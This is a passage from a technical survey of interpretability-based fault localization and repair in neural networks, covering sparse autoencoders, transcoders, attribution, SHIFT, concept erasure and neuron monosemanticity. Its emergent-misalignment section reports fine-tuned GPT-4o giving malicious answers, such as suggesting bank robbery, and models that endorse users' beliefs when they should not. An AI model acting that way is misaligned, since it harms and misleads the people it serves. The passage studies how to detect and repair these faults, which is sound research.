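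*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, so someone still has to work out what each probe detects. The dictionary may also be incomplete, and its reconstructions are imperfect. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, the reconstruction error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. If a fault lies in that error, it can't be traced to any dictionary feature. Their method therefore includes the error at each layer among the possible causes, which shows how much of the effect lies outside the dictionary.

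### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network. It says little about how an MLP block turned one set of features into another, because an SAE feature is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with a transcoder, which has nearly the same design but a different target. It reads the MLP block's input x and tries to predict the block's output:

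z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

An SAE learns to reproduce x, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce the block's output for x. The transcoder has far more hidden units than the block, but only a few are active at a time.

This makes it easier to trace a fault backwards. When one transcoder feature directly affects another in a later layer, at the same position in the text, its contribution is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. The activation depends on the input, but the dot product is fixed by the weights, so it describes the connection on every input. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames triggers some later feature. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would trigger it too,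 but you can work that out from the fixed connections.

They also inspected 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. A transcoder only approximates the block, though, so if it fails to reproduce a fault, its features won't explain that fault.

### Tracing failures to a feature

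Once researchers have a dictionary, they start the search much as DeepFault did, with failing and passing inputs. The more alike the inputs are, the better. Marks and colleagues studied grammar with pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, went further and had one model answer the same prompt repeatedly until they had a good answer and a bad one. The prompt's topic therefore can't explain the difference between the two answers.

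The next step is to score every dictionary feature. The direct way is to set one feature to zero, run the network again, and record the change in some measure m, such as the log-probability of the wrong answer. That takes a separate run for every feature, which is hopeless with two million of them. Attribution estimates all the effects together by assuming that m changes in a straight line:

effect of ablating feature i ≈ −(gradient of m with respect to f_i) × f_i

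Dupre la Tour and Mossing use a version that measures each feature against its usual level. If d is the feature's direction, a the activation vector, ā its average over many prompts, and g the gradient of the model's loss on a given answer, the score is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

They average this over the tokens of the prompt, and subtract the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one.

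A feature gets a high score only if it is unusually active and the answer is sensitive to it. Suppose a model labels a photograph of a husky "wolf". If snow is 3 units above its average and the gradient along its direction is −0.4, it scores 1.2. Pine may be 5 units above average, but it has no effect on the answer, so its gradient and score are both zero. A feature for howling might have a gradient of −2 and still score zero, because nothing in the photograph activates it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that the gradient alone finds features that could cause an answer, while attribution estimates which ones did. DeepFault's validation tested only whether its suspicious neurons could cause an answer.

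The dictionary helps even without attribution. Once snow and sky have separate entries, the sky pictures no longer lower snow's Ochiai score, which goes back up from 0.44 to 0.91.

The straight-line assumption can fail, for instance when a later unit is saturated and small changes have no effect. Marks and colleagues found that relying on it underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they used gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and its replacement.

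Then a person has to inspect the top suspects, usually by reading the passages that activate each one most, and a plausible label can mislead them. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took features that seemed to represent reasoning and inserted a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Many "reasoning" features may therefore detect words that tend to occur in reasoning. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that reading a feature's top passages only recovers the contexts in which it appears, and proposes working out its function from the model's weights instead.

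Finally, the engineer ablates the chosen features by subtracting their contributions f_i v_i from the activation vector, where v_i is the direction of feature i. She checks whether the failures stop, preferably on new inputs, and whether unrelated behaviour remains intact.

### SHIFT and the biographies

Marks and colleagues carried out nearly this whole procedure in an experiment they call SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using short biographies and the internal activations of Pythia-70M. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. It identified the profession correctly 62% of the time overall and 24% of the time in the worst of the four groups.

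Attribution on the original, lopsided data picked out 67 features. The researchers looked at each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the job. One of the 55 responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse". Ablating the 55 features removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender, as the table shows. The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender 50% of the time.

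| Classifier | Profession correct | Matches gender | Worst group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT (55 features, chosen by inspection) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the lopsided data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
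| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Human judgement did as well as a selection that used the balanced labels, and better in the worst group. Retraining adjusted only the final linear classifier and used no new labels, yet it brought the worst group within three points of a classifier that had seen balanced data. The researchers had built the dataset and knew which cue they had planted, an advantage that an engineer with an unexplained failure would not have.

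The researchers gave up on running SHIFT with neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Human raters scored the neurons most involved in this task at 36 out of 100 for interpretability, against 81.5 for the features. For the neuron results in the table, the researchers instead chose neurons using gender labels that SHIFT never saw. Even with this advantage, the neurons did much worse than the features.

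That comparison is less fair to neurons than it looks. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of an internal activation, including coordinates of the residual stream, where the axes mostly have no special status. Hidden units inside the MLP blocks might do better. Removing 55 of each is also an unequal test if each neuron contributes less to the behaviour than each feature does. In a grammar task on the same model, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Ablating 55 neurons may therefore have left most of the gender cue in place. The result is good evidence that dictionary features narrow the search to fewer components, but weaker evidence that ablating a large enough set of neurons would fail.

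### Persona features in GPT-4o

The biographies experiment used a tiny model and a planted cue. OpenAI researchers applied dictionary features to a stranger fault in a far larger model. If you fine-tune GPT-4o on bad advice about something narrow, such as car maintenance, it starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, one such model suggested robbing a bank. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

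Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared the model before and after this training. Their SAE had 2.1 million features for the residual stream at the middle layer, and it used a fixed limit of 64 active features per token instead of a sparsity penalty. They ran 44 test prompts through the original model and nine misaligned ones, ranked the features by how much their activation had risen, and kept the top 1,000. Then they steered the model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations at every token. They kept the 40 features that produced the most misaligned answers, adjusted the strength of each so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and ended up with ten.

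The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", responds most to quotes from morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell the model to play one. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. In models trained on a mixture of good and bad examples, its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the models still scored zero on the ordinary misalignment test.

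The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by rise in activation. None of the nine features above it made the final list, but one ranked 573rd did. A big change in activation is evidently a poor guide to cause, which is why Dupre la Tour and Mossing switched to attribution. Using 35 pairs of good and bad answers from a misaligned model, they found that the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activation. They found the same using 148 pairs for a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't.

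One feature ranked highest in both cases. It responds to heated political argument, and the researchers named it "provocative". Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. But the feature itself may not be faulty, because a language model needs something like it to write or understand an angry speech in a play. The steering tests measured only the two unwanted behaviours, so they don't show what the model would lose without the feature.

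A feature with one meaning can have many uses, which is a difficulty for the whole approach. The snow feature in the husky classifier may detect snow perfectly, and the network may also need it to recognize ski slopes. In that case the fault is in the connection from snow to "wolf", and ablating the snow feature to fix the husky errors would damage the network's recognition of ski slopes. A clean dictionary removes the collateral damage that comes from mixing meanings in one unit, but not the damage that comes from ablating a feature with several uses.

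Some faults also come from a feature becoming less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Several related to a helpful assistant persona and were causally linked to aligned behaviour. A search only for unusually active parts would miss them.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found both patterns in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. So the persona result doesn't depend on GPT-4o or on OpenAI's dictionary.

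Directions found without a dictionary provide similar evidence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction. The paper extracts its own persona directions before any model has become misaligned, so they can't merely describe damage that training has already done. It also requires comparing every edit with a random edit of the same size, which is sensible because pushing in almost any direction will disturb something in a layer full of overlapping features.

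Wang and colleagues say that theirs was a relatively easy case because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, an automatic grader could spot it, and the fine-tuning had been brief. The repair was also easy, and they did it without locating anything inside the model. Further training on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. For this fault, the dictionary was more useful for explanation and early warning than for repair.

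### Putting the repair into the network

A dictionary feature exists in the SAE, not in the network, and the model runs normally without it. SHIFT and steering both change activations while the model is running, so the extra components they use have to stay attached. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) raises three objections to this. Steering with SAEs can make the text less coherent, large dictionaries take a lot of computation to run, and anyone who has the model's weights can leave the SAE out and get the original behaviour back. *Steering LLMs?* disputes the pessimism about quality, arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering. The other two objections would apply even if steering worked perfectly.

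A repair that concerns only a few features doesn't require running the whole dictionary. In an SAE with a ReLU, each feature's activation depends only on its own encoder row and bias, so an engineer can copy these into one new neuron, built like the snow-removing neuron in the three-feature example. This doesn't work exactly for OpenAI's kind of SAE, which keeps only a limited number of the strongest activations, so whether one feature is active depends on the others.

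If she is willing to remove the direction on every input, she needs no new parts at all. Suppose she replaces each output vector w_i in an MLP block with

w_i − (v · w_i)v

where v is the unwanted direction. The block's new output is the old output minus its part along v, which is just what projecting out v at inference would give. But other blocks may write along v as well, so she may have to edit them too. And because this edit is always on, every feature that overlaps with v loses a little.

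Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a more selective version called PISCES, which erases a concept such as Harry Potter or guns from a language model. This isn't quite fault repair, since the model's answers about Harry Potter are correct and merely unwanted, but the editing problem is the same. They look for dictionary features whose directions promote words related to the concept, and check the candidates by hand. Then they run the SAE on the neurons' output vectors. This works because the SAE was trained on the outputs of MLP blocks, which are weighted sums of those vectors. Where an output vector strongly contains one of the chosen features, they replace that feature's strength with a negative number, rebuild the vector, and write it back into the model. The features determine what to edit, but the edit changes the neurons themselves, so the model doesn't need the SAE afterward.

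Tests on eleven concepts compared PISCES with four other methods. On Gemma 2 2B, PISCES reduced accuracy on questions about the erased concept to 14% of its original level, while accuracy on similar subjects (such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter) stayed at 84%. ELM, a fine-tuning method, erased about as much but reduced accuracy on similar subjects to 54%. On Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES performed almost identically to RMU, another fine-tuning method. Accuracy on the concept fell to 8% with both, and accuracy on similar subjects was 88% with PISCES and 87% with RMU.

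PISCES did better on Llama at preventing the model from relearning the knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned the edited models on text about the concept, after removing any passages that answered the test questions. Accuracy recovered to 65% of its original level after PISCES and to 93% after RMU. This suggests that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge, while PISCES had removed more of it, though far from all.

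PISCES worked best for concepts with clear features of their own in the dictionary, such as golf and baseball, and poorly for uranium, which had none. Using more features tended to damage general knowledge, probably because each rebuilt vector contains a small error and the errors add up. *PEAK* (2026) edits image generators differently. It uses an SAE to find the features for an unwanted concept, then freezes the SAE and uses those features to guide an optimization of the model's own weights.

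*Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (May 2026) reports a less encouraging result. It tried to add skills to a model by inserting weight changes taken from a fine-tuned copy. Using SAEs to choose which layers to edit gave significant improvement in five of seven subjects. Using them to filter the weight changes, keeping only the part that lay along dictionary features, gave no significant gain in any subject. Even with a dictionary sixteen times as wide, the filter kept only about 3.5% of the change by size. An SAE learns to describe activations, and the weight changes that produce a new behaviour apparently don't line up well with that description. This experiment added abilities and PISCES removed them, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that finding the right feature may not be enough to work out which weights to change.

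### A real flaw in a physics model

*Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen, November 2026) reports the diagnosis and repair of a fault that nobody had planted. The fault was in OmniLearned, a transformer trained on more than a billion jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. One of the model's tasks is to recognize jets produced by a W boson. Adding one very faint particle to a jet should make no real difference, but adding a photon with a thousandth of the jet's momentum reduced the share of W jets that the smallest version of the model accepted from 80% to 54%.

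They traced the problem to a few attention heads, the units that carry information between particles. One head gave the added photon 57% of its attention on average, and restoring that head's output to its value for the unaltered jet removed 58% of the change in the model's score. The flaw came from the training data. OmniLearned was trained on several simulated datasets and had to tell them apart, and two of them differed in how faint a particle they recorded. A photon too faint for the first dataset was therefore evidence that a jet came from a different one. Adding such a photon lowered the model's estimated probability that a jet came from the first dataset from 99% to 1.5%. An earlier model trained only on that dataset didn't have the flaw.

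The researchers then used SAEs to identify three directions and removed them by editing the weights. This eliminated almost all of the flaw and barely changed the model's other responses. They designed the edit using only W jets and ordinary background jets, but it also worked for the other kinds of jet, for the part of the model that generates jets, and for a newly trained part that estimates a jet's mass. One advantage of blaming a shared feature is that a single repair can fix the flaw in every task that uses the feature.

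Fine-tuning with an objective designed for the purpose also removed most of the flaw, though it changed far more parameters. Language-model agents that edited the weights directly, using no gradients and at most 50 queries to the model, did about as well as the repair based on the three directions. The flaw was more spread out in the larger versions of OmniLearned, where more attention heads responded to the photon.

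## The case for returning to neurons

Engineers have to train a dictionary before they can search it for a fault. In late 2026, several researchers argued that engineers could often skip this step because the neurons of current models are legible enough to study directly. If they are right, engineers can go back to searching for faults by ranking the network's own neurons.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

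*Zoom In*, which Nick Cammarata helped write, gave two classic examples of mixing: the neuron that responds to cats and cars, and the car feature that seemed to spread over dog neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew both interpretations in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

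The cat-and-car neuron now appears to detect a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, lists other things that excite it: the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. The original researchers looked for a shared property and found none, but Cammarata now thinks the generated images they relied on misled them. The training photographs contain so many cats and dogs that an optimizer searching for the image that most excites the neuron tends to add whiskers and fur, even if the outline alone would be enough. His newer method keeps the generated image closer to the way real photographs excite the neuron, and also examines what suppresses it.

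A description as loose as "V shape" is easy to find after the fact, but the flames and the fireboat support it, because a neuron that only stored cats and cars together would not be expected to respond to either.

The car circuit was the original evidence for superposition in a real network. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and thought the network stored the car feature among dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. 高 recounts that Cammarata traced gradients and ablated parts of the circuit, then concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, and that the car signal passes through them on its way to the circuits that classify cars and dogs. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published example.

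Suppose the classifier mistakes a fox for a car. Under the old interpretation, the neuron has two functions, and repairing one could damage the other. Under the new interpretation, the neuron correctly detects a V, and the fault lies in whatever part of the network treats a V as strong evidence for a car. This diagnosis is clearer, but zeroing the neuron would still remove the network's V detector.

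### Neurons that grow

Two examples can't show what most neurons do. The last layer of InceptionV1 seemed to be full of arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture and says weak tools made the problem look worse. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, and in larger versions it split into several more specific neurons.

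The harshest test cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No residual stream carries information past that layer, so if a shortage of neurons causes unrelated features to share neurons, it should have happened here. 高 reports that all ten neurons remained interpretable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

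This seems to conflict with the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which it helped for features to share neurons. But the toy features were independent random numbers, so there were no related features to merge, whereas photographs contain many. A crowded layer can also drop some features altogether, even if the features it keeps are easy to interpret.

Cammarata calls the usual pattern recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it begins to respond to related things, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 gives the visual example of a neuron for rapeseed flowers that generalizes to yellow things along one path, to round things along another, and eventually to dogs in flower fields and to broccoli. Anyone who saw only the flowers and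 the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic.

The reason two features share a neuron affects how well an engineer can predict the side effects of a repair. If the network combined them merely because they seldom occur together, knowing which one is faulty gives her almost no information about what else an edit will break. If the neuron's response to one feature developed from its response to the other, she can trace that development to find other features the edit is likely to damage. She may need checkpoints from training to do this, but developers often release only a model's final weights.

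Small networks are a harder case because their neurons are coarse. A neuron that merges ten curve detectors is easy to interpret, but if the network fails only on curves at one angle, no neuron corresponds to that fault.

### How many jobs a neuron has

Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of a gated neuron as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons and found under 2% interpretable by its most generous measure. The model, tools and standard all differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

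The 90% figure depends a lot on how weak an activation the auditor counts. The strongest activations of one neuron concern the *Titanic*, while weaker ones involve other sea voyages, steam engines and further technology of the period, so an auditor who lowers the threshold may find several related jobs instead of one. Setting the threshold as a percentile also gives different results from setting it as a fraction of the neuron's strongest activation. Cammarata says that the figure also varies with depth in the network and with what someone is willing to count as one thing, such as similar idioms in two languages. When he examined smaller samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

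The tools can also make a neuron's jobs look less related than they are. One tool flagged apparently unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, and included one because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

Counting positive and negative poles separately also makes neurons look a little more specialized than they are. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and even those could have two jobs, one for each sign.

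Outside reactions were mixed. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (Newsroom America, 2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's point is compatible with the 90% figure, because researchers could recognize nearly every part of a model and still not know why it behaves as it does.

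### Strong activations and rare roles

A companion paper from November 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supplied more systematic evidence. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass. The model's loss, which measures how little probability it gives to the actual next token, rose by 2.9%.

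For a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058 nats, which multiplies the typical probability of the right token by e^−0.058, or about 0.94. So the model still works fairly well without most of its activations, and a fault search could reasonably start with the strong ones. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

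However, average loss can hide a rare fault. Suppose that removing weak activations raises the loss by 10 nats on one token in a thousand, which makes the right answer about 22,000 times less likely on those tokens. The average loss would rise by only 0.01 nats. An engineer investigating those tokens would need to repeat the ablation on them before ignoring the weak activations.

Tigges and colleagues then studied what the strong activations do. Two passages can look unrelated to a person even when a neuron serves the same purpose in both, so the researchers compared activations by the computations they were part of. They traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons used the result, then clustered these small circuits into groups they call modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one whose causal effect was much larger than the others'. One exception is a neuron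 for Colorado that also has a rare tornado mode.

Suppose the model makes mistakes about tornadoes because of that neuron. Over ordinary text, the Colorado mode accounts for nearly all of the neuron's effect, so a short description would rightly mention Colorado. On the failing inputs, the tornado mode may be the only one that matters. An engineer needs to know which mode is active when the failure occurs, and a description of the neuron's usual behavior could mislead her. She can't remove the tornado mode by deleting the neuron's output vector, because the Colorado mode uses the same vector. But different earlier neurons activate the two modes, so she may be able to weaken the connections behind the tornado mode without changing the Colorado mode.

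AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions. A judge model that saw only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation on each token where the neuron was strongly active. Substituting these simulated values for an ablated neuron's activations repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered restorable. Some text written using the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

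The detection test is the least demanding of these. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so a vague description is enough to pass. Fault localization has to separate failing inputs from similar passing ones, and a description that works against random text may be useless for that. The simulation test is closer to what a repair needs because it measures whether the description captures the neuron's effect on the model.

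Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic", but argue that neurons are tractable on the whole. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAE features.

### What a neuron adds

Most work on polysemantic neurons starts from the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the model's output. A neuron that activates on unrelated passages may still have a simple function if it makes the same useful contribution each time.

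One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model toward outputting the token "John", both when a prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when a prompt asks about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes computer security with the New Testament. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention John.

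The Swish factor of a gated neuron is large only if the gate is open, and for the John neuron this happens only when the other factor is negative. The neuron therefore promotes "John" through negative activations, which subtract its output vector. Someone who examined only the positive activations would be studying cases where the Swish factor is close to zero, and DeepFault's threshold would miss all the activations that promote "John".

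Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with a technique called the J-lens, and checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it leaves open how many different situations activate a neuron, and whether the neuron adds one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative.

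So a neuron that adds one thing at a time may still add different things on failing and passing inputs. Suppose that 100 tests fail and 900 pass. A neuron is strongly negative on 80 of the failures and 20 of the passes, and strongly positive on 400 other passes. Its Ochiai score depends on what counts as active:

| What counts as active | Failures | Passes | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive activations only | 0 | 400 | 0 |
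| Either sign | 80 | 420 | 0.36 |
| Negative activations only | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |

Scoring the two poles separately makes the neuron easier to find, but both poles still use the same output vector. If the engineer rewrites that vector to fix the 80 failures, she also changes what the neuron does on the 420 passing tests. She might do better to edit the gate or input weights so that the neuron stays inactive on the failing inputs.

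Even a neuron with a single output can be hard to repair. If the model answered "John" when asked about some other password cracker, an engineer could trace the mistake to the John neuron and weaken its output vector. The model might then fail to name John as the author of the Gospel. As with the snow feature and the ski slopes, the repair does damage because the model uses a clean part for several purposes.

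In the companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds a fixed direction to the stream in certain contexts. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a reason to be careful with this description. He trained one steering vector that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, depending on which of four strengths he used. He also trained two vectors that each steered well for one task but steered for an unrelated one when added together. A neuron likewise adds its output vector at many strengths, and always alongside the outputs of many other neurons. Hewitt optimized his vectors to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary neurons do. But it means that the direction of an output vector can't guarantee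 a fixed effect, so an engineer should test a suspect neuron at the strengths it reaches on the failing inputs.

Shone and Dunlap's second finding was that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Earlier work had suggested that the way a model represents a concept changes from one layer to the next, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. The finding helps a fault search, which usually ranks neurons from every layer in one list. If several neurons in different layers push towards the same wrong word, an engineer can recognize them as parts of one fault. That will often be necessary, since Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons.

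### Where the crowding happens

If neurons mostly represent single features, the theoretical case for superposition would have to apply elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) proposes the residual stream. Linsefors expects features to overlap there, but not in the MLP neurons, in a well-trained transformer that is close to full capacity.

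Part of the argument is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, because every layer writes to it. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 in all, and they share a stream of 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neuron output vectors for every dimension, before counting what the attention blocks write.

Linsefors argues that if neurons shared features, the network would have too much noise, because overlap in the residual stream already causes interference. The network could try to correct the errors, but this would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If a block does fewer separate things than it has neurons, its neurons don't need to share features.

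The more VPD misses, the weaker that last piece of evidence is. The argument about noise is also a judgement about trade-offs, and Adler and Shavit's theoretical work showed that computing with shared neurons is possible in principle. Linsefors's expectation does fit the experiment in which 50 neurons, trained on squared error, dropped half of their 100 features.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026) supports the half of the argument about the stream. The researchers studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional stream, and worked out the direct connection between every pair of units that communicate through the stream. The largest direct connection from the token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", to the output favours "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, the connection can only make predictions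 worse. It apparently exists because thousands of connections have to pass through 256 dimensions.

The paper accepts the older view that MLP neurons are polysemantic, citing earlier work, and replaces them with transcoder features without testing whether that was necessary.

Interference in the residual stream could cause a fault even in a network where every neuron is monosemantic. If one neuron's output vector happens to overlap with another's input weights, the first can activate the second when it shouldn't. Each neuron would look normal when examined alone, and a ranking of neurons might identify either one as the source of the fault.

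A large connection may have little practical effect. In the tiny transformer, other paths usually outweighed "utions", which affected the output about a thousandth as much as the most effective connections from "IN" did. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. An engineer looking for an accidental connection should therefore measure how much each one affects the failing outputs, not just how large it is.

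### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the share of neurons to keep, and measured how many neurons each model needed on every token.

In all four families of dense models, which have no experts to choose between, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

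| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Some of the rise in Gemma 3 is due to depth, since the smallest model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The number per layer still increases sixfold, from under 800 to about 4,600.

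The share in Goodfire's own test also looks less impressive once all the active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they left untouched a shared expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed for the same loss to 12%, so the model is still sparser than any of the Gemma models, but by less than the original 7.8% suggests.

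Expert neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are because the router has already selected the tokens they receive. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where routing depends much less on token identity.

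The counts affect the size of the search. None of this shows that individual neurons are hard to understand, and inneratom-ai had yet to run their planned test of the 90% claim. If 2% to 4% of the poles in the largest Gemma 3 were unexplained, as in Qwen3-32B, nobody would understand between about 5,700 and 11,400 of the neurons it needed on each token. A single failure may depend on far fewer neurons than the 286,000 that keep predictions nearly intact across all kinds of text, and comparing a failing input with a similar passing one should eliminate most of them. Still, there may be many neurons to check even if each is easy to understand, and the number apparently increases as models grow.

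### The texts behind the descriptions

How clean a neuron looks also depends on the text used to test it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes Goodfire's work but asks which prompts and documents its conclusions rest on. Interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a theory that explains familiar text well may fail there. The post suggests testing on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, the odd tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It also suggests that an explanation should have to predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

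This objection matters especially for fault localization, because the inputs that a network handles badly may be rare in a general collection of text. Suppose a neuron responds to Colorado in 999 of 1,000 strong activations and to a malicious string of symbols in the other one. A description based on ordinary text will be accurate almost all the time but omit the one case that an engineer is looking for. Cammarata's own observation about the *Titanic* neuron suggests that the same problem could arise even with ordinary text, since a failure could depend on one of the weaker, related responses that a high threshold excludes.

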